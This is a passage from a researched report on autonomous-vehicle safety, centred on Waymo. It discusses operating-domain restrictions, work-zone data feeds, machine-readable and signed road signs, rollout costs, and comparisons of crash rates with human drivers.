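The two cases include both sorts of limit. Waymo needed only the map to enforce its bans on all freeway driving and its removal of flood-prone roads. Keeping the cars out of the Phoenix construction zones should have been almost as easy, because the work was planned. A schedule of ramp closures could have kept the cars away even though they couldn't read the signs. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes of this kind as well as better recognition. The next section covers whether road authorities can reliably supply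 such information in digital form.

A restriction can rely less on perception only by covering more than the hazard itself. In the Bay Area case, a schedule might have identified the stretch of road, but the cars still had to work out from the cones which lanes were closed. In Atlanta, neither the map nor the weather alert could show water on a particular street. Waymo could have excluded every road in the city at the first sign of rain. That limit would have depended very little on perception, but it would have stopped the service often.

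Some closures have no fixed place. In a traffic break, like the one the Waymo car tried to pass on Interstate 280, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one and staying behind the police. To mark a traffic break, a map would need a boundary that moved with the patrol car. An officer directing traffic by hand is a similar problem. In May a Waymo car stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo filed a separate recall over that collision and finished updating the cars on 6 November.

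A formula shows how much a restriction can compensate for weak perception. For closures, or for any other excluded condition,

entries = H × g × (m + (1 − m) × r)

Here H is the number of closures the fleet would meet with no restriction, and g is the share of them that advance information does not exclude. As in the school-bus formula, m is the share the car does not recognise, and r is the share of recognised closures it enters anyway.

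Suppose the fleet would encounter 1,000 closures, m is 2% and r is 1%. With no advance information, the cars enter about 30 closures. If a schedule covers 95% of the closures, they enter about 1.5. No plausible software update would reduce the number that much in a few days.

That result is probably too optimistic, because the closures missing from the schedule aren't typical. Many will be emergencies, where a police car blocks the lane before anyone has put out signs or cones. If the cars fail to recognise 20% of these, the number of entries rises to about ten. A company that measured recognition only on planned closures, with their standard rows of cones, would underestimate the number of entries.

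Once someone notices a hazard, the company can mark the area off-limits on the cars' map, but cars that arrive before the company does this are still at risk. If 12 cars an hour use a road, on average six will reach a new hazard during a half-hour delay, but only 0.4 will during a two-minute delay. California's two-minute rule is therefore useful, although it doesn't protect the first car to reach a hazard, and the two minutes start only when an official sends the request.

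The cars can also warn each other, but a car that doesn't recognise a closure can't warn the others about it. It's unclear from Waymo's filing whether the seven Bay Area cars drove into the same closure. If they did, none of the first six sent a warning that stopped the next car.

### Noticing that a limit has been passed

A car that misses the sign at the ramp may still detect that it is in the wrong place from the cones, machines and workers in a construction zone, or from lanes that don't match the map. Together, these cues give the software more evidence than a single sign, and Waymo's June update uses them to slow the car when it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is a mild enough response to be reasonable even when the software is uncertain. However, the car slows only once it is already among the people the closure was meant to protect.

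The car then has to leave or find a safe place to stop. Engineers call the stopped state a minimal risk condition, but the risk depends heavily on where the car stops. A car at the kerb of a quiet street is in nobody's way, while one stopped in a live freeway lane can cause the kind of collision the restriction was meant to prevent.

During the San Francisco storm, a car stopped at a junction in the lane with the shallowest water and held up traffic, according to Infobae. Another car carrying a passenger stood in a flooded junction for half an hour before staff could move it remotely to the right-hand lane. In early May, a car had already stalled at water on an Austin street while human drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty, Traffic Technology Today reported. These cars avoided the San Antonio error, but they blocked roads that ambulances and fire engines might have needed.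 Pausing the service before a storm, as Waymo did on 23 November, avoids having to find dozens of safe stopping places in the rain.

A car with someone in the driver's seat can also hand over control. California has given one company a permit to deploy a Level 3 car, which needs a human operator, according to the California State Assembly. The company, Mercedes-Benz, got state approval for its Drive Pilot system in 2023. At that time, the car could drive itself only on certain freeways, in daylight and clear weather, at up to 40 mph, and where lane markings were clear and there was no construction. The driver could look away from the road but had to be ready to take over.

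When such a car reaches a limit, it requests a handover to the driver, and if nobody responds, it stops. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for systems of this kind, generally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop. At 40 mph, it travels about 180 metres in ten seconds. That leaves plenty of time for a handover before an exit that the map shows a mile ahead, but not before a lane closure that the cameras first detect 100 metres away.

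The human makes the response safer, because a driver who has taken over can steer around the cones or follow an officer's directions. The human is much less help in noticing that the car has reached its limit. If the software fails to recognise the construction, the car sends no request to take over, and a driver who is permitted to read a newspaper may not look up. Remote assistance has the same weakness. By contrast, a driver using Level 2 driver assistance has to watch the road all the time, so noticing a closure depends on the driver's attention rather than on the software.

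### What the restriction costs

The strongest argument for restricting where and when the cars drive is that it can be done quickly. Waymo applied its flood limits to 3,791 cars on the day of the accident. After the seven Bay Area entries, it restricted freeway driving in one day, while the new software took six weeks to reach every car. A company can also restrict driving before it knows the cause of a problem. On 19 May, Waymo could keep its cars off freeways without knowing why they had driven between the cones.

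Restricting where the cars drive makes the service worse for riders. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Engadget, 2026) says that losing freeways in California could change the cars' routes, the length of rides and how the cost compares with Uber or Lyft. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 60 mph and about 29 minutes at 25 mph.

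Part of the risk also moves elsewhere, because the diverted cars drive through junctions and past pedestrians that a freeway doesn't have, and some passengers will choose a human driver instead. Whether the ban reduces total harm depends on how dangerous the closures were compared with the extra miles on city streets, and Waymo's incident reports under the closed-lane recalls don't quantify that. The 24 known entries into closures caused no reported collision, but many involved cars driving at speed where people might have been working. By the rule of three, this record is still compatible with a collision in up to about 12% of entries.

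A service that stops for bad weather also has to decide how early to stop. Suppose streets in a city flood on ten days a year. A service that pauses only for official alerts might be off the road on eight of those days but still have cars on the road during the other two floods. One that pauses whenever heavy rain is forecast might avoid all ten floods but also lose 30 days without flooding, so it would be closed for 40 days, or 11% of the year. Better perception of water would let the service run on most of those days. The restriction is therefore a temporary substitute for better perception, and the operating days it loses are a fair measure of what that improvement would be worth.

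Austin's school district asked Waymo to halt service during school hours, the easiest kind of restriction to enforce because it depends only on the time of day. Waymo refused, though it accepted far larger losses of service over floods and freeways. Ease of enforcement is evidently not the only thing that decides whether a company will adopt a limit.

### Starting small and expanding

A restricted domain lets a company begin service before its cars can drive everywhere. A fleet confined to the streets of one mapped city meets a limited set of signs, and staff can check each permanent one in advance. A smaller share of signs are then unfamiliar, so the cars have fewer chances to misread one. Waymo didn't have to handle ramp closures before carrying passengers on city streets, which it did for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

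This argument is sound as long as the company treats each expansion as a new claim that needs its own evidence. Miles on city streets show very little about how the cars handle cones on a freeway. Even a long freeway record may contain few closures, and the better a company routes its cars around closures, the less evidence it collects about them. A clean record may then show that the restriction worked, but not how the cars would drive without it.

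Averages also conceal the effect of expansion. Suppose a fleet meets one unseen sign per million miles in its old area and 100 per million in a new one. If the new area accounts for 5% of the miles, the rate for the whole fleet is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six per million. That is six times the old rate, but passengers in the new area are exposed to a rate about 17 times the fleet average.

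New places can also bring new weather. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026 but is still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times. Until the testing is finished, Waymo needs either a reliable way to keep the cars off snowy roads or a good reason to think they can handle them. The first snow of the season can start in the middle of a trip. Signs about chains and winter tyres will also be new to a fleet trained in Phoenix.

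Before lifting the freeway ban, California's DMV wants evidence that Waymo's driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo can gather some of this evidence from test cars with specialists at the wheel, but it will need to encounter many closures. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. The specialists would also have to wait to intervene until the software had clearly made its choice, which is hard when the car is heading for a row of cones at 60 mph.

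## Rebuilding road signs for machines

A road authority can make signs easier for cars to read by standardising them, keeping them in better repair, or adding a code that only machines can see. It can also publish the rules as data, so that a car knows about a speed limit or a closure without reading the sign. A better sign or a code helps only if the car's sensors have a clear view of it. Data can reach a car miles away, but someone has to keep the data correct.

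### More uniform signs

According to the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), software that detects a sign and then picks its class from a list still has trouble with signs that are rare, weathered, partly hidden, similar to one another or different between regions. A road authority can reduce most of these problems by cutting back trees, replacing faded plates and using standard designs instead of its own.

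The US rule book for signs, signals and road markings is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). Its 11th edition, which took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2023), has a new Part 5 on automated vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) lists driving automation systems among the operators that signs can be aimed at. States may amend the manual, and California's version is dated 18 January 2026. Its chapter on signs and markings, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), mostly lists things that agencies "should consider".

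Under the recommendations, agencies should make clear which lane or road a sign applies to, for example where parallel roads have different speed limits. In Lazar and colleagues' tests, 36% of the signs that the software marked as relevant didn't apply to the car, so clearer placement could help a lot. Agencies should also avoid putting too much information on one sign or in one place. If they need a sign that isn't in the manual, they should follow the standard design for that type of sign.

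This last recommendation could help with unseen signs. Ruiz and Serrat's system was far better at placing new signs in the right group when the signs came from a collection with standard shapes. If the shapes and colours explain that gap, a car is more likely to recognise at least that a new sign is a prohibition when the sign follows a standard format.

The manual also recommends considering the refresh rate of electronic signs. Their LEDs flash too quickly for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can catch them while they are dark. If the LEDs are lit for two milliseconds in every ten and the camera's exposure lasts one millisecond, only about 30% of frames will catch any light from a given LED. If the LEDs flash 1,000 times a second, every frame will catch some light from them.

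For roadworks, the recommendations include consistent spacing and mounting heights for signs, wider reflective bands on cones and barrels, and a sign marking the end of the work. Crews should also remove old lane markings promptly, because software can mistake the remnants for a lane and steer the car out of position. Most of these measures are cheap and also help human drivers, but the manual includes no estimate of how many errors they would prevent.

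A redesign can also introduce signs that a car's software hasn't been trained to recognize. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained classifiers on artificial images of the pictograms used in the two countries and of a new set intended to be easier for people to read. The classifiers did poorly on designs missing from their training data, even though the visual differences were small. Retraining should solve this, so the risk is greatest while new signs are appearing and some cars still have old software. A robotaxi company can update its fleet in a couple of weeks, as Waymo did after the school-bus incidents, but a family car may keep the same software for years.

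### Codes that drivers can't see

A machine-readable sign has a pattern, usually a grid like a barcode, in its reflective film. The pattern shows up in infrared light but not to the human eye. The car lights the sign with an infrared lamp, photographs it, decodes the grid and looks up what it means. The MUTCD permits such codes but, according to Caltrans, requires that they be invisible to people and not make the sign harder for them to recognise.

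The manufacturer 3M tested coded signs with Michigan's transport department on a 12-mile stretch of Interstate 75, according to slides by 3M (2018). The company cited the 2017 sticker experiments as a reason to have a second, coded way to confirm what a sign is. ForConstructionPros' *How Connected Vehicles Make Work Zones Safer* reports that ten of the orange barrels in the trial's roadworks had barcodes that infrared devices in the test vehicles could read. In Texas, researchers demonstrated invisible codes that could alert a car going the wrong way, according to Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Testing of New Technology for Traffic Signs Shows Great Promise*.

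To judge the codes, a road authority would need to know how often cars read them at each distance and speed, in rain and when the codes are dirty. No such figures from the Michigan trial appear to be public, but simple geometry gives an idea of how far away cars can read them.

A sign 200 metres away may be only 10 pixels wide in a camera image, as noted in the first section. Its width in pixels at a distance of D metres is then 2,000/D. Suppose the code fills the sign, is n cells wide and needs two pixels per cell. The car can read it from

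D = 1,000 / n metres

A grid eight cells wide is readable from 125 metres and one 24 cells wide from about 42 metres. A longer lens would increase both distances, but the car would still have to be closer to read a code that holds more information.

Identifying a sign's type takes little information. Nine bits can distinguish 512 types, more than the 454 in Zhao and colleagues' collection. An eight-by-eight grid has 64 cells, so designers can use the spare ones for error correction. The simplest method is to print each bit three times and take the majority value, so that a sticker over one copy doesn't change the result.

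Error correction fails if an attacker alters enough cells to turn one valid code into another. *Reliable Smart Road Signs* (2019) proposes a detector for such tampering, designed for an attacker who knows how to choose the best alteration. The paper evaluates the detector with numerical examples rather than signs on a road. It also suggests that cars that pass the same sign could check it jointly and so share the burden of false alarms.

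The best argument for codes is that they could help with signs that were not in the training data. A government that introduces a new sign has to make every copy anyway, so it can put a code on each one. A developer could then add one line to a table instead of collecting photographs and retraining a classifier. If the code spelled out the rule, such as "closed to all vehicles", the developer might not even need to add that line. But the code is on the same plate as the sign, so a parked lorry hides both, and snow may too.

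### Publishing the rule as data

In England, the legal basis for many speed limits, one-way streets and parking restrictions is a traffic regulation order, usually on paper. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central store of digital versions, free to anyone who registers. When an authority makes an order, it publishes a record in a standard format. A developer's computers download the record and update the fleet's map. The map could in principle include a new speed limit before anyone has put up the sign, and the cars would follow the limit from the date it applies.

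The digital version is an extract and has no legal force. If a clerk types 40 instead of 30, the limit is still 30, and a car that relies on the data will exceed it. Reading the sign is therefore still useful as a check on the data.

The service opened as a public trial in late 2025, after a private trial with more than 30 organisations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025). Publishing orders in the format set out in the Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* will become mandatory only when further legislation is in force. Parliament had not voted on the regulations at the end of September 2026, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay, which sells councils software for publishing the orders, expects councils to have about 12 weeks after the vote to comply, and expects the requirement to cover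 only new orders.

If councils digitise only new orders, the data will remain incomplete for a long time. Suppose a council replaces 3% of its orders each year, chosen at random. After ten years, it will have replaced about 26% of its original orders with digital ones (1 − 0.97^10). Councils can also convert their old orders voluntarily, which would matter more to a developer than the deadline.

The United States has a working system for reporting roadworks, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Road authorities use this common format to report where and when they are closing lanes, and the U.S. Department of Transportation intends it for both automated driving systems and human drivers. The national registry had 40 active data feeds in June 2026, according to Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026). Private companies can supply feeds too, so this is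 not a count of states. A successor standard, Connected Work Zones, came out in 2025, and Colorado, Massachusetts and Illinois already use it.

A feed may also be incomplete. *Connected Work Zone Verification and Validation Survey Results* (2025), from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, includes answers from Caltrans, California's transport department, which enters about 50,000 closure requests a month in its own system. Caltrans' *LCS Field Short Description* lists fields in those records for closures that affect on-ramps, off-ramps and connectors. But Caltrans said in the survey that its work with the national format was still at the research stage, so a developer that wants California's closures may have to handle a separate format.

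Colorado pointed out that the national format has no proper place for closures unrelated to roadworks, such as those after a crash. The Volpe Center expected to publish formats for incidents and weather in the autumn of 2026. Until authorities adopt them, the feeds will do little to warn autonomous vehicles about floods.

### When the crew starts before the feed

Caltrans says its data update one to two minutes after a change. This is the time from when somebody enters the change in the system, and a crew may have moved the cones long before that. The full delay is

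delay = time until someone reports the change + time to enter and approve it + time to publish it + time until the car downloads it

Caltrans' figure covers only the third term. The last term depends on how often the company asks for new data, because the feeds send updates only when asked. Colorado told ITE that frequent requests put a heavy load on the computers at both ends, and asked for a version that sends changes immediately.

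The first term is probably the largest. In Colorado, contractors report their work to staff at a traffic centre, who enter it. *Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* compares such reports with when and where crews switched on arrow boards, the trailers with a lit arrow that direct drivers out of a closed lane. At verified work zones in Iowa, crews switched on the boards an average of 290 minutes before the reported start time and 0.99 miles before the reported starting point.

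If that were typical of ramp closures, on a road used by 12 robotaxis an hour, 58 would arrive after the crew had started but before the time in the feed. But the average may be misleading, because it would also be 288 minutes if nine crews started on time and one switched its board on two days early. A developer needs to know what share of closures begin before the feed shows them, and the average doesn't show that. Part of the one-mile difference may also be deliberate, since the arrow board has to stand ahead of the work.

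The same study found that when crews switched on an arrow board, it was near a recorded work zone only 31.1% of the time in Iowa, 11.3% in Wisconsin and 1.2% in Colorado. Some of the unmatched boards were probably in a depot or being tested, because 38% of all switch-ons were more than 50 feet from the nearest road. Others may have been at real closures that nobody had reported, so a car can't safely assume that an arrow board is a mistake just because the feed doesn't mention it.

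Boards that report their own position would remove much of the delay. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) describes how merging data from such devices with the planned schedule makes the feed more accurate and reduces manual work. Colorado uses these boards at only a limited number of sites and has no reliable way to link a board to a particular closure, so its software estimates the match from place and time.

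### A speed limit, a closed ramp and a school bus

A permanent speed limit sign is the easiest to replace with data. Waymo's cars already have the limit on their map, so a code on the sign would add little. A digital order would help when the limit changes. A family car without a detailed map would gain more from both the code and the order.

The ramp closures in Phoenix are a better test, because by Waymo's account the cars failed to recognise the signs. A code on those signs could have corrected that error if the cars could read it in time. A feed could have kept the cars off the ramps. In the previous section's formula, the number of entries depends on g, the share of closures that advance information doesn't exclude. If a feed lists 90% of closures and is on time for 80% of those, it excludes 72%, and g is 28%. In the earlier example, where the fleet would meet 1,000 closures, entries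 fall from about 30 to about eight. To get below one, the feed has to list about 99% of closures and be on time for about 99% of those. A feed that lists every closure but is late for half of them excludes fewer closures than one that misses a quarter but is always on time.

A school bus's stop arm moves with the bus and is out only briefly at each stop, so no map or regulation order can include it. The arm already has a standard design, and a code on it would be readable only from nearby. A tracking app isn't enough either, because it reports the bus's position but not whether the arm is out. If the app updates every 30 seconds, a bus travelling at 30 mph may also be 400 metres from its last reported position.

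The bus would need to broadcast a radio message to nearby cars when the driver switches on the red lights. This might have prevented the violation on 12 January 2026, when the Waymo car asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals, because the broadcast could have given the car that information. It would not have helped in the earlier incidents if, as Waymo says, the cars recognised the signals and drove on anyway. The district would also have to equip all 519 of its buses, and the cars would still have to recognise buses from elsewhere and buses with broken transmitters.

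### What a digital signature proves

If cars obey messages, someone may try to forge them. A digital signature protects against this with a pair of linked keys. The road authority keeps one key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the contents of a message. The car checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single digit of the message, the check fails, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key.

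The signature shows who approved the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. If a contractor enters the wrong ramp, the authority's computer will still sign the message. California and Colorado told ITE that they control access with user accounts, which keeps outsiders from editing the data but doesn't prevent errors by authorised users.

An old message also keeps its valid signature, so an attacker could record "ramp open" on Monday and resend it on Tuesday after the ramp has closed. The usual remedy is an expiry time. If messages expire after ten minutes, an attacker can reuse one for at most ten minutes, but a car that has been without a connection for longer than that has no valid information about the ramp.

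A jammer can block the message, and the car may then treat every ramp as open. The authority can prevent this by regularly sending a signed, complete list of closures, even when the list is empty. A car that hasn't received a recent list would then detect that it was missing information.

Signatures are harder to fit on a printed code. A common type is 512 bits long. A grid 24 cells wide has 576 cells, which leaves 64 bits for the message, just enough for the type of sign, its position to within about ten metres and an expiry date. The position matters because a thief could otherwise move a genuine sign to another road. The grid would have no cells left for error correction. By the formula above, a car could read it from about 42 metres, or a second and a half before passing it at 65 mph. A shorter code could refer the car to a signed record it had already downloaded, but the sign would then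 depend on published data.

The car can limit the harm from bad data by treating "closed" and "open" messages differently. A "closed" message alone should keep it off a ramp, since a false closure only causes a detour, but the car should never ignore cones because of an "open" message. A wrong or forged message can then disrupt the service, but it can't by itself send a car into a work zone. The car still needs to recognise the cones, so the developer can't rely on the data alone.

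### What it would cost

The choice of signs matters more than the technology, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation uses round numbers for illustration: four million miles of public road in the United States, ten signs per mile, a sign life of 15 years, $200 to replace a sign early, and $20 to add a code to a sign that is due for replacement.

| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
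| Replace every sign now | 40 million × $200 | $8 billion |
| Add codes as signs wear out | 2.7 million a year × $20 | About $53 million a year for 15 years |
| Code the signs for California's lane closures | 1,700 closures a day × 10 signs × $200 | $3.4 million |

The last row uses Caltrans' figure of 50,000 closure requests a month and an assumed length of one day per closure. Longer closures would need more signs, and some requests never lead to a closure. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would be tiny compared with replacing permanent signs, because crews reuse temporary signs. Temporary signs are also the ones a robotaxi's map is most likely to lack.

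Adding codes only when worn-out signs are replaced is cheap but slow. Half of the signs would have codes after seven and a half years, if their ages are evenly spread. States, counties and cities own different roads and would each have to take part, so one city might finish before the next begins.

Putting codes on only some signs still helps. If a car misreads 1% of ordinary signs and 0.1% of coded ones, coding half the signs cuts the average error rate to 0.55%. This works only if the car never treats a missing code as evidence that a sign is fake. A fleet in a city without codes gets no benefit. Until every sign has a code, the developer still needs software that recognizes uncoded signs, so partial coverage reduces errors without saving development work.

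Digital data cost less than metal signs. The British government is giving each highway authority in England £37,000 towards digital orders, or about £5.9 million for roughly 160 authorities, according to AppyWay. The payment is for one year, but each authority will have to keep its data correct for as long as it makes orders.

### Should the road adapt or the car?

In July 2025 a group of British transport organisations and companies asked the government for a firm deadline for digital orders. They argued that automated vehicles could not interpret and comply with the rules of the road unless those rules were machine-readable (Moran, 2025, *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*). AppyWay's chief executive led the campaign, so at least one signatory stood to profit, though the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, also signed. The claim is too strong, because Waymo's cars in the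 United States have carried passengers for years with maps that the company made itself. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an official source would spare each developer from having to discover every change by driving past it.

Some American road authorities also want to adapt. Wisconsin's transport department, WisDOT, tells agencies to take machine vision into account in their signs and markings. Pennsylvania's department found that automated vehicles being tested did poorly in work zones and routinely needed human intervention, according to Traffic Technology Today. It won an $8.4 million federal grant to find out whether better connections, more visible equipment and detailed maps would help, according to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*. These authorities have a reason to act even if robotaxis remain rare, because clearer signs and earlier warnings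 may also help human drivers. About 850 people died in US work zone crashes in 2024, according to the Volpe Center.

The opposing view is that developers who choose to put cars on the road should make them cope with the road as it is. Maletzky and colleagues conclude that manufacturers must take special care to handle the small differences between old and new pictograms and between countries. They do not ask road authorities to keep the designs fixed. California's DMV took a similar position after the freeway incidents, when it required evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones before Waymo could return. Public money spent on signs for robotaxis would also benefit a few large companies, at least at first. A car that is safe only on adapted roads also needs a reliable way to detect when it has left them.

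Each side has a point about different signs. A council knows months ahead that it will change a speed limit, so it makes little sense for every developer to discover the change separately. Only the car can deal with a hand-painted board at a flooded road. The authority knows about planned closures in advance, but the car needs to recognise them too, because the crew may start early.

When a company relies on a feed, its safety depends on contractors it doesn't employ. In Colorado's answers to ITE, a commenter asked whether contractors are contractually obliged to report the status of their work. In Florida, contractors mark a closure as active in the state's system when they close the lane and cancel it when they reopen the lane. Without replacing any signs, other states could make this a condition of lane-closure permits and penalize crews that put out cones before reporting them.

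## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

A regulator could judge the whole vehicle by its results instead of testing how well it reads signs. On this view, perception is good enough when the car crashes and injures people less often than human drivers do on the same roads. A missed sign then counts only if somebody gets hurt, and the car gets credit for anything that makes up for a weak camera, such as a map, lidar or cautious driving. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, has some sympathy with this view. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record of about 40,000 deaths a year in the United States.

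### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated web page, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Crashes | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
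| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the top three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo gives. They can be used to check roughly how much chance could have affected the results. If the human figures are exact and crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. The 95% interval for the reduction is then 85% to 99% for serious crashes and 79% to 85% for all injury crashes.

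The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles. It found similar reductions in injury crashes, 96% in those at intersections and 92% in those involving pedestrians, according to Waymo (2025). Suspected serious injuries were 85% lower, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The web page uses the same methods on nearly five times as many miles.

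### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

For its data on human drivers, Waymo uses police crash reports and official mileage for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then has to account for three differences between this data and its own.

People don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo must report even very minor ones to NHTSA. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and it raises the human injury count because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human counts for airbag deployments or serious injuries because it has no estimate of how many go unreported.

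Crash rates also vary from street to street, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive:

benchmark = s_1 × r_1 + s_2 × r_2 + …

Here s_1 is the share of Waymo's miles in the first area, r_1 is the human crash rate in that area, and so on. Suppose humans have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If 20% of human driving is downtown, the city's average human rate is 2.8. If 70% of Waymo's driving is downtown, the human benchmark for Waymo is 4.8.

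The comparison also depends on whether you count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human mileage total includes both vehicles' miles. When a robotaxi collides with another vehicle, the fleet's total usually includes only the robotaxi's miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

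The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it suitable for judging whether replacing today's drivers reduces crashes, but not whether the car drives as well as a careful person. Professional drivers might be a fairer standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. Waymo says it knows of no public data that would currently support such a comparison across a wide range of crash types.

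### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took every crash report that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, had a human driving or weren't really crashes, which left 736. They read the written account of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

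Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about the same as the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The results for particular types of crash are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but it came from only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. The Waymo car hit the vehicle in front in only two of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. Other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones, though the interval just includes no difference. These crashes are worth watching because they are the kind that needless braking for a phantom sign would cause. Waymo's own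 page also shows the smallest reduction for this type of crash.

Teoh and colleagues list several reservations. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The airbag data help address this last reservation, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployments is 82%, the same as for injuries.

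The check isn't fully independent either, because the mileage comes from Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators, which requires no mileage but doesn't show how often any of them crash. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but warns that the data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. A regulator that wanted to judge cars by results would first have to make companies report their miles.

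### How much the benchmark matters

Two reasonable benchmarks for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of about five. Waymo estimates 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably geographic, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's gives most weight to the streets its cars use. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city, which is 90% below its own benchmark. Their rate is 47% lower even than the IIHS benchmark, although that comparison is unfair to Waymo because it mixes different periods and doesn't correct for location or reporting.

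The same reasoning works for any objection to the benchmark. If the fair human rate is a fraction k of the one Waymo used, then

reduction in injury crashes = 1 − 0.18 / k

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human crash rate falls to about 68% of the published figure, and Waymo's rate is 74% lower than the human rate. If leaving out drunk, tired and distracted drivers halved the published human rate, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower. With both changes, it would be 47% lower. Waymo would be no better than the human benchmark only if a fair human rate were less than a fifth of the published one.

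A robotaxi is also newer than the average car. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that automatic emergency braking could account for a fleet's whole safety advantage and hide software that drives worse than a person would in the same car. They call this a risk subsidy. Insurance claims provide a partial answer. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo worked on the claims study with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Liability claims also depend partly on fault, so they measure something narrower than crashes.

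There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on the same kind of streets, but the 82% estimate of the reduction is less certain than it looks.

### What the mileage can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a fleet with a good record needs a long time to show that it is as safe as human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by the research organisation RAND, starts from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate per mile) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one.

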